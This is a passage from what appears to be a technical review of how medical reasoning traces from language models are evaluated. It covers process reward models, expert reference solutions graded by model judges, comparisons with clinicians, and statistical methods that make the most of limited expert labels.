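| GPT-5.4 | 75.4% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.6% | 76.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.7% | 82.5% |
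| GLM-4.7 | 72.4% | 76.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.7% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 70.4% | 70.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67.8% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65.4% | 81.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.6% | 41.5% |
| Med-PRM | 56.1% | 83.8% |
| PRM trained on the benchmark | 86.6% | 75.7% |

Smaller open models did worse than most of these. They included five medical models (HuatuoGPT-o1, Meditron3, Meerkat, TxGemma and UltraMedical) and several general reasoning models, such as QwQ-32B and Sky-T1-32B-Flash. Sky-T1 scored highest among them, with 65.4%.

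The trained PRM has by far the highest score, although it caught fewer wrong steps than GPT-5.4. It scored higher because it accepted 95.2% of the correct steps, compared with 74.3% for GPT-5.4. Med-PRM caught more wrong steps than any of the nine large models but rejected so many correct steps that it scored only slightly better than chance. In traces with redundant steps, it rejected 59% of the correct steps.

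False alarms would matter even more in practice, where most steps are correct. If 20 of 1,000 steps were false and the rates stayed the same, GPT-5.4 would catch 16 of them and wrongly flag about 250 correct ones, which a physician would have to read. The trained PRM would catch 15 and wrongly flag 47.

Some of the trained PRM's lead probably comes from being trained on what the benchmark counts as an error. The critics were instructed to find clear medical or logical errors, but their instructions did not list the 14 error types. A critic could reasonably accept an unnecessary scan as harmless, while the PRM's training data labelled many such steps as wrong.

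The critics' scores also depend on how they are asked to grade each step. On 800 of the questions, the team had four critics give each step a validity score instead of a plus or minus sign. GPT-5.4 and GLM-4.7 both averaged 80.5%, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 79.4%, and GPT-5.2 averaged 79.2%. The selection of questions may explain part of the rise, but GLM-4.7's eight-point gain suggests that the main results underestimate at least some critics. Newer models would probably score even higher.

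The next table shows how often the trained PRM caught each type of error.

| What the planted error does | Caught |
|---|---|
| Gets a number or dose wrong | 97.5% |
| Dismisses a valid alternative | 96.8% |
| Follows a distracting detail | 95.5% |
| Adds a redundant step | 94.6% |
| Argues in a circle | 91.5% |
| Invents a finding | 86.4% |
| Confidently contradicts the case description | 86.3% |
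| Considers too few diagnoses | 84.9% |
| Ignores the patient's context | 81.0% |
| Confuses timing or sequence | 73.6% |
| Contradicts an earlier step | 71.3% |
| Overlooks a safety risk | 68.8% |
| Makes a false medical claim | 67.2% |
| Skips a prerequisite | 53.4% |

The PRM did best on several errors that are visible in the wording, such as an added step or a sweeping dismissal of other treatments. It did worst on errors that can be detected only with medical knowledge or by checking for something missing. Some of the most dangerous errors are in this group, and the PRM missed a third of the errors of the same type as the ferritin mistake. Completeness steps like those of Wang and colleagues might help with skipped prerequisites, since the PRM would have a step where it could record the omission.

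### What physician review adds to training

In three pairs of training runs, *MedPRMBench* compared PRMs trained on physician-reviewed labels with PRMs trained on the automatic labels. With review, the share of wrong steps caught rose 6.55 percentage points, and the share of clean traces with at least one false alarm fell from 5.6% to 2.1%.

The overall score rose by only 1.7 points, partly because the PRMs with reviewed labels rejected slightly more correct steps in corrupted traces. The chance that a PRM scores a random wrong step below a random correct one rose by only 0.8 points. Review thus seems to have affected the dividing line between correct and wrong steps more than how well the PRMs rank them. The test labels had gone through the same review, so the PRMs may also have learned the reviewers' conventions about what counts as an error.

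Whether this justifies two readings of every training trace depends on the use. For a system that warns doctors about mistakes, catching 6.55 more errors in every hundred seems valuable. A developer with less money could use automatic labels for training and have physicians review only the test set, where a wrong label distorts every result.

### Choosing answers with the trained PRM

An earlier version of the *MedPRMBench* paper tested whether the trained PRM could also choose among 64 traces for an exam question. This PRM came from a slightly different training run and had an overall score of 87.1%. Three small models wrote the traces for questions from MedQA and from MedMCQA, a collection based on Indian medical entrance exams. The table gives the share of right answers.

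| Model and exam | Self-consistency | Best-of-64 | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MedQA | 74.5% | 73.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, MedMCQA | 63.8% | 62.5% | 64.6% |
| Meerkat-8B, MedQA | 75.7% | 72.2% | 76.4% |
| Meerkat-8B, MedMCQA | 62.6% | 60.9% | 63.2% |
| UltraMedical-8B, MedQA | 78.2% | 78.4% | 79.1% |
| UltraMedical-8B, MedMCQA | 66.3% | 65.8% | 67.2% |

Best-of-64, which relies on the PRM alone, did worse than self-consistency in five of the six settings. In the sixth, it answered about two more of the 1,273 questions correctly. Combining the PRM with self-consistency did best in all six settings, but beat self-consistency alone by only 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points. As described in the paper, the combined method picks the answer whose best trace has the highest score. That would always give the same result as best-of-64, so the team presumably used something closer to a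 weighted vote.

Med-PRM showed the opposite pattern. It scored barely above chance on the planted errors but beat self-consistency in Yun and colleagues' tests, although those tests used traces from another model. A high score on planted errors is therefore a poor reason to expect better answers. These results don't prove that the new PRM fails on natural errors, because finding errors and choosing answers are different skills, as Zhang, Zheng and colleagues' results in mathematics also showed.

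### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

The benchmark has no separate test on errors that models made themselves, but several of the team's checks suggest that planted errors are easier to recognise than those. In one check, the team trained a simple program that only counts words to tell correct steps from wrong ones. It saw single steps, without the question or the rest of the trace. Although the correct and wrong steps were matched for length and position, the program scored 67.6%, where guessing would give about 50%. It could therefore often identify planted errors from their wording alone.

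In another check, the team paired every trace with a question about a different patient. Many steps should then have stopped making sense, yet 96.7% of the PRM's labels stayed the same. Even for errors that involve ignoring the patient's context, 96.6% of its verdicts did not change. The PRM can get some context from the trace itself, which often repeats the main facts of the case, but a physician would notice at once that the trace was about a different patient.

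The PRM also caught more of the errors planted in traces based on experts' reasoning (81.3%) than in traces written by models (69.1%). The team cites this as evidence against the worry that corrupted model-written text is too easy to recognise. But the difference could also arise because a sentence by a language model stands out in a doctor's text. If so, the lower figure is the better guide to how well the PRM catches natural errors, because a model's own mistakes are in the same style as the rest of its trace. Two of the six other models that the team compared showed the opposite pattern, so style can't fully explain the results.

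Planted errors also cover only the types their designers thought of. A PRM trained without any questions containing safety errors had a detection rate for those errors 20 percentage points lower than a PRM trained on equally many questions that included some. For false medical claims, the difference was 10 points. PRMs would presumably also miss more natural errors of types that nobody planted. The designers also chose how often each type occurs, and their severity formula rated 97% of the corrupted test traces as major or critical. Trivial slips are probably much more common in real traces.

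The best evidence for training on planted errors comes from mathematics. The team tested their medical PRM on the benchmark that Zhang, Zheng and colleagues used, which contains solutions in which people had located natural errors. It reached an F1 of 55.3, compared with at most 10.8 for the same model before training. A PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K reached 56.4, but the difference could be due to chance. So training on planted medical errors can teach a model to report natural errors, even in another subject.

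But a PRM built from Llama 3.1 8B instead of Qwen3-8B scored only 25.2, although the two PRMs did equally well on the planted medical errors. Qwen3-8B had probably already learned enough mathematics to detect the mistakes, and the training taught it to report them. If so, training on planted errors may do little to help a PRM catch mistakes about medical facts that the underlying model has not learned. Mathematical labels are not a substitute, since the PRM trained on those in PRM800K caught only 4.7% of the wrong steps in the medical traces.

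A direct test would be to have physicians mark the natural errors in ordinary traces, then compare the share of these that a PRM catches with the share of planted errors it catches. With 200 natural errors, the result would be accurate to within about six percentage points. If 2% of steps are false, physicians would have to read about 10,000 steps to find 200 errors, which would take 167 hours at a minute per step. That is a small fraction of the effort spent reviewing the benchmark.

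## Expert-written reference solutions graded by a model

A physician can write down how she would solve a question, and a language model can then compare any number of traces with her solution, including traces from models released years later. When physicians label traces or confirm planted errors instead, they have to read each new trace for the same question.

### How MedThink-Bench grades a trace

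Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, tested this idea with a benchmark called MedThink-Bench. Medical experts chose its 500 multi-step reasoning questions from ten public collections, including MedQA and MedMCQA. The questions cover ten domains: pathology, anatomy and physiology, disease diagnosis, diagnostic workup, treatment, pharmacology, prognosis, hospital discharge, public health, and policy and ethics.

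In Zhou and colleagues' preprint, two physicians independently wrote out the steps that lead to each question's answer. If they disagreed, a third examined the case and decided on the final version. Some of them may not be physicians, because the ten people credited with this work come from departments that include surgery, cardiology, nursing, dentistry and data science.

The finished solution is a list of separate points. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, receives the question, the complete trace and one of these points, and answers whether the trace supports that point. It repeats this for every point, and the trace's score is

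R = (number of expert points that the trace supports) / (number of expert points)

Zhou and colleagues called the method LLM-w-Ref in the preprint and LLM-w-Rationale in the published paper. The judge can find a point from the expert's solution anywhere in the trace, so the trace may be longer or follow a different order.

### Full marks for a false step

Suppose a haematologist writes four points for the anaemic woman from the first section, and a model grades two traces against them. The first is the original trace, with the ferritin mistake in step 3. The second is much shorter: "She is anaemic, and a ferritin of 6 µg/L has practically no explanation other than iron deficiency."

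| Expert's point | Trace with the ferritin mistake | Short trace |
|---|---|---|
| Low haemoglobin means anaemia | yes | yes |
| Small red cells suggest iron deficiency or thalassaemia | yes | no |
| A ferritin of 6 means empty iron stores | yes | yes |
| Heavy periods explain the lost iron | yes | no |
| Score | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The score measures how many of the expected points a trace covers. The first trace covers all four and loses no marks for its false claim about inflammation, because the claim contradicts none of them. If the haematologist had added that inflammation raises ferritin, the trace would have lost a mark. The short trace reaches the diagnosis by a valid route but gets only half marks, much as GUIDER's reward penalised valid alternative paths.

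*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) recommends giving credit for clinically defensible equivalents of the expert's steps. This would be fairer to the short trace, but the judge would then need enough medical knowledge to recognise an equivalent, and the reference was supposed to remove that need.

A second score is needed to catch false claims. *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases* (Qiu, Wu et al., 2025) measures completeness, the share of reference steps that a trace contains, separately from factuality, the share of the trace's own steps that are correct. The trace with the ferritin mistake would get 1.0 for completeness and 0.8 for factuality. In tests of five reasoning models on published patient cases, about 90% of the steps were correct, but the models often left out important ones. A model checked the facts against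 online sources, so the factuality score has the same weaknesses as other labels based on retrieved texts.

Physicians can also list errors in advance. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), physicians wrote 2,992 criteria for 365 real laboratory reports, and 715 of these criteria describe dangerous mistakes. An answer that makes any of these mistakes gets no points for that case. The criteria catch only mistakes that a physician thought to list, and few would think to list a false remark about inflammation for a patient who has none.

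### Agreement with experts

Zhou and colleagues had experts grade traces from twelve models. For each trace, they recorded how many steps the question required and how many of those the trace contained. The table compares these scores with three kinds of automatic grading. The first column of results gives the range of correlations across the twelve models. The second gives Kendall's τ, which measures how similarly two methods rank the models, with 1 for the same order and 0 for no relationship.

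| Grading method | Correlation with expert scores | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with the expert's points | 0.68 to 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Judge without them | 0.01 to 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Text-similarity measures | −0.17 to 0.45 | −0.39 to 0 |

Twelve models form 66 pairs. If there were no ties, a τ of 0.88 means that the judge with the expert's points put 62 pairs in the same order as the experts. Without those points, it matched the experts' order on only 35 pairs, barely more than the 33 expected by chance.

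The judge without a reference had the correct answer but had to determine which steps the question required. It gave every model an average score between 0.82 and 0.91, while the experts' averages ranged from 0.45 to 0.76. Perhaps it inferred the required steps from the trace it was reading, and so found most of them there. The text-similarity measures compare the wording of the trace with that of the expert's solution. One of them, BERTScore, gave its highest score to Med42-70B, the model the experts ranked last.

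These results show that a cheap model can check a trace against an expert's list of steps almost as an expert would. They are much weaker evidence that it can detect false steps, because the experts' scores also measured coverage. The same ten people wrote the reference solutions and graded the traces, and according to one passage in the paper, they graded by checking for the annotated steps. If so, the judge and the experts worked from the same list, which would make high agreement easier to reach.

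The judge also made mistakes at this narrower task. On average, the experts disagreed with about 15% of its positive verdicts, and it missed about 16% of theirs. In one case it gave credit for an idea that appeared in the trace but was later rejected. Scores also depended on the choice of judge. Larger judges gave Llama 3.3 70B's traces average scores of 0.52 to 0.55, while three small Llama models gave the same traces 0.70 to 0.89.

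### When writing solutions saves time

The experts needed about 62 hours to grade one model's 500 traces, or 7.4 minutes per trace. GPT-4o-mini took 52 minutes, 1.4% of that time, and cost $0.80.

This comparison leaves out the time spent writing the solutions. If two physicians work on each question and each needs 20 minutes, the 500 solutions would take 333 hours of physician time, which is more than grading five models by hand. The method would start to save expert time with the sixth model, and grading further models would take almost no more of it.

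Grading against expert-written solutions suits a fixed test better than training. Training on 10,000 new questions requires 10,000 new solutions. The scores also can't serve as step labels for a PRM, because they show which expected points are missing but not which written steps are wrong.

### Better reasoning, worse answers?

OpenAI's o3 got 69.2% of its final answers right, the most of the twelve models. MedGemma-27B, a much smaller medical model from Google, got 38.4% right but had the highest reasoning score, 0.76 from the experts and 0.77 from the judge. HuatuoGPT-o1-70B got 49.0% right and also scored higher than o3 on reasoning.

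Even if MedGemma covered every expected point on the questions it got right, it must have covered 61% of the points on the questions it got wrong. Zhou and colleagues explain the reversal by noting that a model can reach a wrong answer through partly valid reasoning and a right answer through flawed reasoning. Both happen, but it is doubtful that MedGemma reasons better than o3. The score counts every point equally, so a trace that covers most of the expected points can score well even if it fails at the one that decides between two diagnoses.

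Length may also contribute, since a longer trace has more chances to mention an expected point. Zhao and colleagues asked two models for concise, normal and detailed answers to the same questions, and both models' scores rose with length. OpenAI does not release o3's full reasoning, so graders could credit only what appeared in its visible answer.

Coverage seems to reflect something physicians value. In *MedGuideX* (2026), a small medical model covered 62.8% of the reference steps and GPT-5 covered 50.8%. Two physicians compared the models' reasoning on 30 cases that both models had diagnosed correctly. They found the small model's reasoning more complete in 36 comparisons and GPT-5's in three, although the selection of cases favoured the small model. Their judgments of conciseness were almost evenly split, 17 to 16.

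### Model judges and clinicians in Rwanda

Model judges did much worse in a study from Rwanda. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) evaluated about 3,000 answers to 524 questions that Rwandan community health workers had written to simulate requests for clinical advice. The answers came from five language models and local clinicians.

Six general practitioners from a district hospital, each with three to five years of experience, evaluated the answers in two groups, each with two raters and a supervisor. The raters scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria, such as agreement with medical consensus, omission of important information, likelihood of harm and understanding of the local context. They then discussed any scores that differed by more than one point.

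Five model judges received the same criteria and four examples with scores, but no reference answers. A judge counted as matching the clinicians on a criterion if its expected score was at least 95% likely to be within 0.2 points of theirs.

| Judge | Criteria matched, out of 11 | Main tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 | mixed |
| MedGemma | 3 | mixed |
| GPT-5 | 2 | harsher on 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | more lenient on 8 |
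| GPT-OSS | 0 | mixed |

According to the paper's discussion section, GPT-5 had only one match. Combining the judges into a weighted "jury" raised the best result to five criteria, but Williams and colleagues chose the weights to fit the same clinicians' scores, so that result is probably optimistic. A jury with equal weights matched only one.

All the judges failed at rating demographic bias, meaning different treatment of patients because of traits such as age, gender, ethnicity or income. They gave nearly every answer a perfect score, while the local clinicians saw possible bias in some. Most judges also favoured long answers, despite instructions to ignore length. For each standard deviation of extra length, the odds of a higher rating rose by 20% when the clinicians or GPT-5 did the rating, but more than tripled when Gemini did.

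The clinicians are also an imperfect standard. They strongly favoured answers by other clinicians, and Williams and colleagues point out that when a model judge disagrees with the clinicians, the judge may sometimes be right. But the clinicians knew the setting. They cost $9.17 per answer, about 75 times as much as the most expensive judge.

### Why the two studies differ

Part of the difference comes from how the researchers measured agreement. Zhou and colleagues mainly used correlation with expert scores, which doesn't change if a judge scores every trace 0.2 too high. The same constant leniency could count as a failure in the Rwandan study, although a developer can correct it statistically with a sample of expert scores. But the judges in the Rwandan study also ranked the answers differently from the clinicians. The average rank correlation between a judge and a clinician was 0.24, compared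 with 0.37 between two clinicians.

The reference probably matters more. Zhou and colleagues' judge also agreed poorly with experts when it had no reference, with correlations of at most 0.27. The tasks differ too, since a multiple-choice question has a known answer and advice to a health worker often does not. But in both tasks, a judge without a reference has to infer what a good answer contains.

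A checklist helps only if its contents are right. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three models as judges of whether answers to patients left out important information. On questions about pregnancy and young people's mental health, the judges used model-written checklists and did no better than chance. Across the study's usable settings, when a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing only 24.6% of the time. In one case, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the patient's abdomen, while the judge flagged the lack of a warning about pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy.

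Model judges do much better when physicians write the criteria for each case. Zhao and colleagues compared their automatic grader with three physicians on 1,296 yes-or-no judgments. The grader's Cohen's kappa with the physicians' majority vote was 0.86, while the physicians' kappa with their colleagues averaged 0.81. The grader's kappa fell to 0.70 on whether an answer correctly applied evidence to the patient, which was also where the physicians agreed least. All the answers came from a single model, so the grader might do worse on answers from other models.

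Clinicians in Rwanda could write such criteria for their own patients and include local knowledge, such as which drugs a rural clinic has in stock. The judge would then have to follow the criteria even where they conflict with what it learned in training. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing reference answers with wrong ones and asking judges to grade strictly by the reference. On one set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, but GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. An older judge might therefore mark down an answer that follows a Rwandan guideline where the guideline differs from international practice.

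Demographic bias is harder to turn into a list of expected points, because it can lie in an assumption about the patient rather than a missing fact. Judges can miss such subtle problems even when they do well on clearer ones. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), a panel of three judges agreed almost perfectly with two clinicians on whether a model had given in to a patient's demands. But the panel never found that a model had avoided the issue, while the two clinicians found this in 5% and 11% of the conversations.

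*AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking a judge against physicians separately for each criterion. The Rwandan results support this. Claude's ratings were close to the clinicians' when averaged over all eleven criteria, but did not match them on seven.

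## Getting the most from a few hundred expert judgments

A model judge can label every step in a large collection of medical traces, but some of its labels will be wrong. A developer with a few hundred expert judgments can use them to estimate how many steps are false, or to find the false steps. The estimate requires experts to judge steps drawn at random, while the search works best when they judge steps that are likely to be false or mislabelled.

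In an invented collection of 10,000 steps, 2,310 (23.1%) are false. Experts check 450 random steps, as many as in an audit described in the next section. The judge flags 80% of the false steps (a sensitivity of 0.80) and passes 85% of the sound ones (a specificity of 0.85). It therefore flags 1,848 false steps and about 1,154 sound ones, together 30% of all steps. A developer who trusted the judge would overestimate the error rate by about seven percentage points.

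The experts' labels alone give an estimate with a standard error of √(0.231 × 0.769 / 450), or 2.0 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 27%. This assumes that the experts are right and that the steps are independent. Hidden items with known answers can test the first assumption. If the 450 steps came from only 45 traces, and labels within a trace had a correlation of 0.1, the standard error would be 2.7 points. Drawing one step from each of 450 traces avoids this problem, but the experts have to read 450 case descriptions.

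### Correcting for the judge's error rates

The share of steps that the judge flags, p, depends on the true error rate θ:

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is 0.15 / 0.65, or 23.1%. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges.

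If the developer knew the judge's error rates exactly, the standard error would be only 0.7 points. But estimating them from the same 450 steps, of which only about 104 are false, raises it to 2.8 points, so she would do better to ignore the judge. The correction also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

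Measuring the judge's error rates once and reusing them assumes that they stay the same. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), for example, used 164 pairs of review comments to measure how well GPT-5.4 recognises similar comments, then applied the correction to 65,704 pairs. Suppose the judge's specificity falls from 0.85 to 0.80 on traces from a new model. A developer who still uses 0.85 would get an estimate of 29%, even if the new model makes no more errors than the old one.

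### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a method that doesn't require the judge's error rates. It takes the judge's average and adds the average difference between expert and judge on the sample. Let eⱼ be 1 if the expert marks step j as false and 0 otherwise, gⱼ the same for the judge, and m the number of steps the experts checked:

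estimate = p + (1/m) Σⱼ (eⱼ − gⱼ)

Suppose the sample contains, by chance, more false steps than usual. The experts mark 112 of the 450 as false (24.9%), and the judge flags 144 of them (32.0%). The average difference is −7.1 points, so the estimate is 30.0% − 7.1 points = 22.9%. The judge flagged a larger share of steps in the sample than elsewhere, which suggests that the experts' 24.9% is too high.

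With this judge, however, the standard error is 1.9 points, only slightly lower than the 2.0 from the experts alone. The judge disagrees with the experts on 16% of steps, so the differences between its labels and theirs vary almost as much as the experts' labels do. With a worse judge, whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.70, the standard error would rise to 2.5 points.

Angelopoulos (2023), in *PPI++*, deals with this by giving the judge a weight λ:

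estimate = (1/m) Σⱼ eⱼ + λ [ p − (1/m) Σⱼ gⱼ ]

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The best weight in the example is 0.52, though in practice the developer has to estimate it from the sample. The table shows standard errors in percentage points, calculated with formulas from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

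| Method | Sensitivity 0.80, specificity 0.85 | Sensitivity 0.95, specificity 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Error-rate correction | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| The same, with the best weight | 1.6 | 0.9 |

Chen and colleagues prove that, for large samples, the weighted method is at least as precise as the other two and the error-rate correction is the least precise of the three. They also tested the methods on people's choices between two chatbots' answers, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and about 40 to 50 human labels per comparison. The judges were poor, with sensitivity and specificity totalling between 1.14 and 1.46. On a scale from 0 to 1, the error-rate correction gave confidence intervals 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which are practically useless, while the weighted method's were 0.27 to 0.30 wide.

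### How much expert time a judge saves

Without the weight, a mediocre judge saves almost no expert time. In the example, prediction-powered inference with this judge needs about 420 expert labels to match the precision of 450 labels without a judge. With the best weight, it needs about 294, roughly a third fewer than 450. With the better judge, even without the weight, 450 expert labels are as informative as more than 1,800 without a judge.

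*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) gives a formula for how many expert labels a study needs when an LLM judge also rates the items. Suppose the study would need n* expert labels without a judge, and ρ is the correlation between the expert's ratings and the best prediction of them from the judge's ratings. With the judge, the study still needs at least n* × (1 − ρ²) expert labels, however many items the judge labels. If n* is 200 and ρ² is 0.70, the minimum is 60, and 65 are enough if the judge labels 2,000 items. With a mediocre judge, whose ρ² is 0.36, the minimum is 128. A developer needs a pilot study to find ρ² for her own judge.

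For comparing two models, the relevant correlation is between the experts' score differences and the judge's. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) show in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that the square of this correlation is roughly the share of human labels saved. In their machine translation tests, checking both systems' outputs for the same inputs was generally more efficient than using different inputs for each system.

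There is also a limit on how much a judge can reduce the number of expert labels needed for new models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that a judge no more capable than the model it evaluates can at best halve that number. The better judge in the table cuts it by about three quarters, so it would presumably have to know more medicine than the model whose steps it labels.

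### Stratified sampling

Prediction-powered inference uses the judge's labels after the experts have finished. In stratified sampling, the developer uses these labels beforehand to divide the steps into groups, then draws a random sample from each group for the experts to check and weights the results by group size.

Suppose the experts check 206 of the flagged steps and find 127 false (61.7%), then check 244 of the passed steps and find 16 false (6.6%). Since the judge flagged 30% of all steps, the estimated share of all steps that are false is 0.30 × 61.7 + 0.70 × 6.6 = 23.1%. The standard error is 1.5 points, slightly smaller than with the weighted method. But the developer has to apply the group weights, because the raw share of false steps in this sample is 32%.

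She can also group steps by subject and check more of them where the judge is weak, but this is probably not worth much effort. Kim cites a study in which experts' agreement with model judges ranged from a weighted kappa of 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of empathic communication. But Kim calculates that adjusting the sample to such differences reduces the number of expert labels needed by at most 12.9% in the cases considered, and by only about 2% when the differences are moderate.

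### Sending disagreements to experts

The same mediocre judge is much more useful for finding errors. If the experts check 450 of the steps it flagged, they will find about 277 false ones, compared with 104 in a random sample. But they will never see the 462 false steps it passed.

A second judge can catch some of these. The developer accepts a label when the judges agree and asks an expert when they don't. If the judges give scores rather than correct-or-wrong labels, she has to decide how far apart two scores must be to count as disagreement.

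Sinha, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026), in *VERDICT*, offer one way to measure this, which they developed for questions about images. One model acts as three judges with different instructions. They score whether a step matches the image, whether it follows logically, and whether it keeps to the question. The method then moves the scores towards each other:

adjusted score = (average of the other judges' adjusted scores + λ × own score) / (1 + λ)

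The score of a judge with a higher λ moves less. λ is 1.5 for the image judge, 1.0 for the logic judge and 0.8 for the relevance judge. If their scores are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively, they become about 0.80, 0.55 and 0.77. The dispersion, which is the average distance of these new scores from their mean, is 0.11. VERDICT accepts a step only if the mean is above 0.6 and the dispersion is below 0.1, so it rejects this one. It would accept a step with three scores of 0.7, even though the average of the original scores is the same.

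VERDICT has the model write three candidates for each step and chooses among them without involving experts. This raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 66.3% to 70.2%, while choosing the candidate with the highest plain average gave 68.7%. A developer could instead send steps with high dispersion to a physician, but many of those steps would be sound. Incorrect traces had a higher dispersion than correct ones only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

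The extra computing is considerable. With three judges and three candidates, each step needs nine scores, and the whole process takes 3.8 times as long if the model produces the scores one after another. A developer would need only three scores per step to label existing traces.

### Errors that all judges share

Referral by disagreement fails when every judge makes the same mistake. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge this but leave open how often it happens. Kohli measured it with nine models from seven companies, which judged whether one sentence follows from another. The correct label was the majority vote of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. For k judges with an average correlation φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

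k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

All nine AI judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of these unanimous verdicts were wrong. Sending the other 681 items to people would have caught about 250 of the 280 wrong majority verdicts, but they would have had to check two thirds of the data. Choosing judges from different companies helped little, since the most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many of the items were ambiguous even to people, so the figures for medical facts could be quite different.

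The next table shows how such a correlation would affect the results for the 10,000 steps. It assumes two judges, each with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.85, whose errors have a correlation of 0.39 among false steps and among sound ones.

| Judges' labels | False steps | Sound steps |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag the step | 1,623 | 556 |
| They disagree | 450 | 1,194 |
| Both pass the step | 237 | 5,940 |

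Experts would have to check the 1,644 steps on which the judges disagree. Only 27% of these are false, hardly more than in a random sample, but checking them would still be useful because the judges' labels are least reliable there. The other 237 false steps would never reach an expert. If the judges' errors were independent, experts would miss only 92. The missed steps would probably include any false claim that sounds right to most models, as the ferritin mistake might.

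*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) used disagreement between labels to choose which questions physicians would check. The study examined 1,047 test questions that ask for a medical score, such as a patient's risk of bleeding. Five runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculated each score without seeing the original label, and a new label generally required four of them to agree. At least 27% of the original labels were probably wrong or impossible to calculate. Physicians then worked out the answers to 50 questions on which the old and new labels differed strongly, mostly without seeing either label. The new labels matched the physicians' answers 74% of the time, compared with 20% for the old ones.

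The 50 judgments also improved labels that no physician had checked. When one showed that Gemini had misread a scoring rule, the team corrected other questions about the same score. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes a similar approach. Experts label disputed cases and explain their choices, and a model uses the explanations to revise the labelling instructions. The experts don't see the models' labels, which could bias them.

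But Ye and colleagues chose the 50 questions because the old and new labels disagreed on them, so their results don't show how often both labels gave the same wrong answer. They warn that the five runs use the same model and instructions, so voting would not catch a consistent misreading.

### Choosing steps to label for training

A developer training a PRM can select for labelling the traces that the model is likely to learn most from. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in mathematics in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*. They gave a PRM many separate output layers that each score every step. They had a trace labelled and trained the PRM on it only if, at some step up to the first predicted error, the layers disagreed or their average score was not close to 0 or 1.

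Trained on labels for half of the 100,000 available traces, this PRM matched one trained on all of them, with an F1 of 67.3 on the benchmark of natural errors that Zhang, Zheng and colleagues used. Randomly selecting the same number of traces gave a score 3.3 points lower. If the saving carried over to medicine, the cost of labelling the 10,000 traces from the first section would fall from $250,000 to $125,000. Whether it would is uncertain, because a language model supplied all the labels in this experiment. The method also misses some errors, since steps that the PRM is confidently wrong about won't be selected for labelling.

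*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) also selects traces for training, but it ranks them using labels already produced from sampled continuations. This reduces the amount of training data but not the amount of labelling.

Emadi derives where to place a limited number of checks in a long trace. If every step loses the same share of information about earlier ones, even spacing is best, so with four checks for a 40-step trace an expert would read every tenth step. If some steps lose more, the checks should be closer together around those steps. Placing checks this way helps a developer judge the unchecked steps from what follows them, but it would not help with the ferritin mistake, which affects no later step.

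### One sample for both aims

Steps chosen for disagreement can't simply replace a random sample. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) found in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that every method they tested gave biased estimates when the chance of having a label depended on the missing values themselves. They also found that confidence intervals become too narrow when the same data are used for both training and estimation, so a developer who used expert labels to improve her judge needs new labels to correct it.

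She can still pursue both aims with one sample if she sets each step's chance of selection herself and gives every step some chance. Suppose she draws 150 random steps from each row of the table above. The experts would find about 159 false steps, compared with 104 in a simple random sample of 450. If she weighted each group's results by the group's size, her estimate of the overall error rate would have a standard error of 1.4 percentage points instead of 2.0. About six of the 150 steps that both judges passed would be false, which is enough to show that the judges share some errors but too few to estimate precisely how many.

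## Training on teacher-written traces: better answers, more false steps

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a stronger teacher's traces, usually without any expert checking the steps. *ReasonMed* (2025) alone contains 370,000 medical reasoning examples generated by language models.

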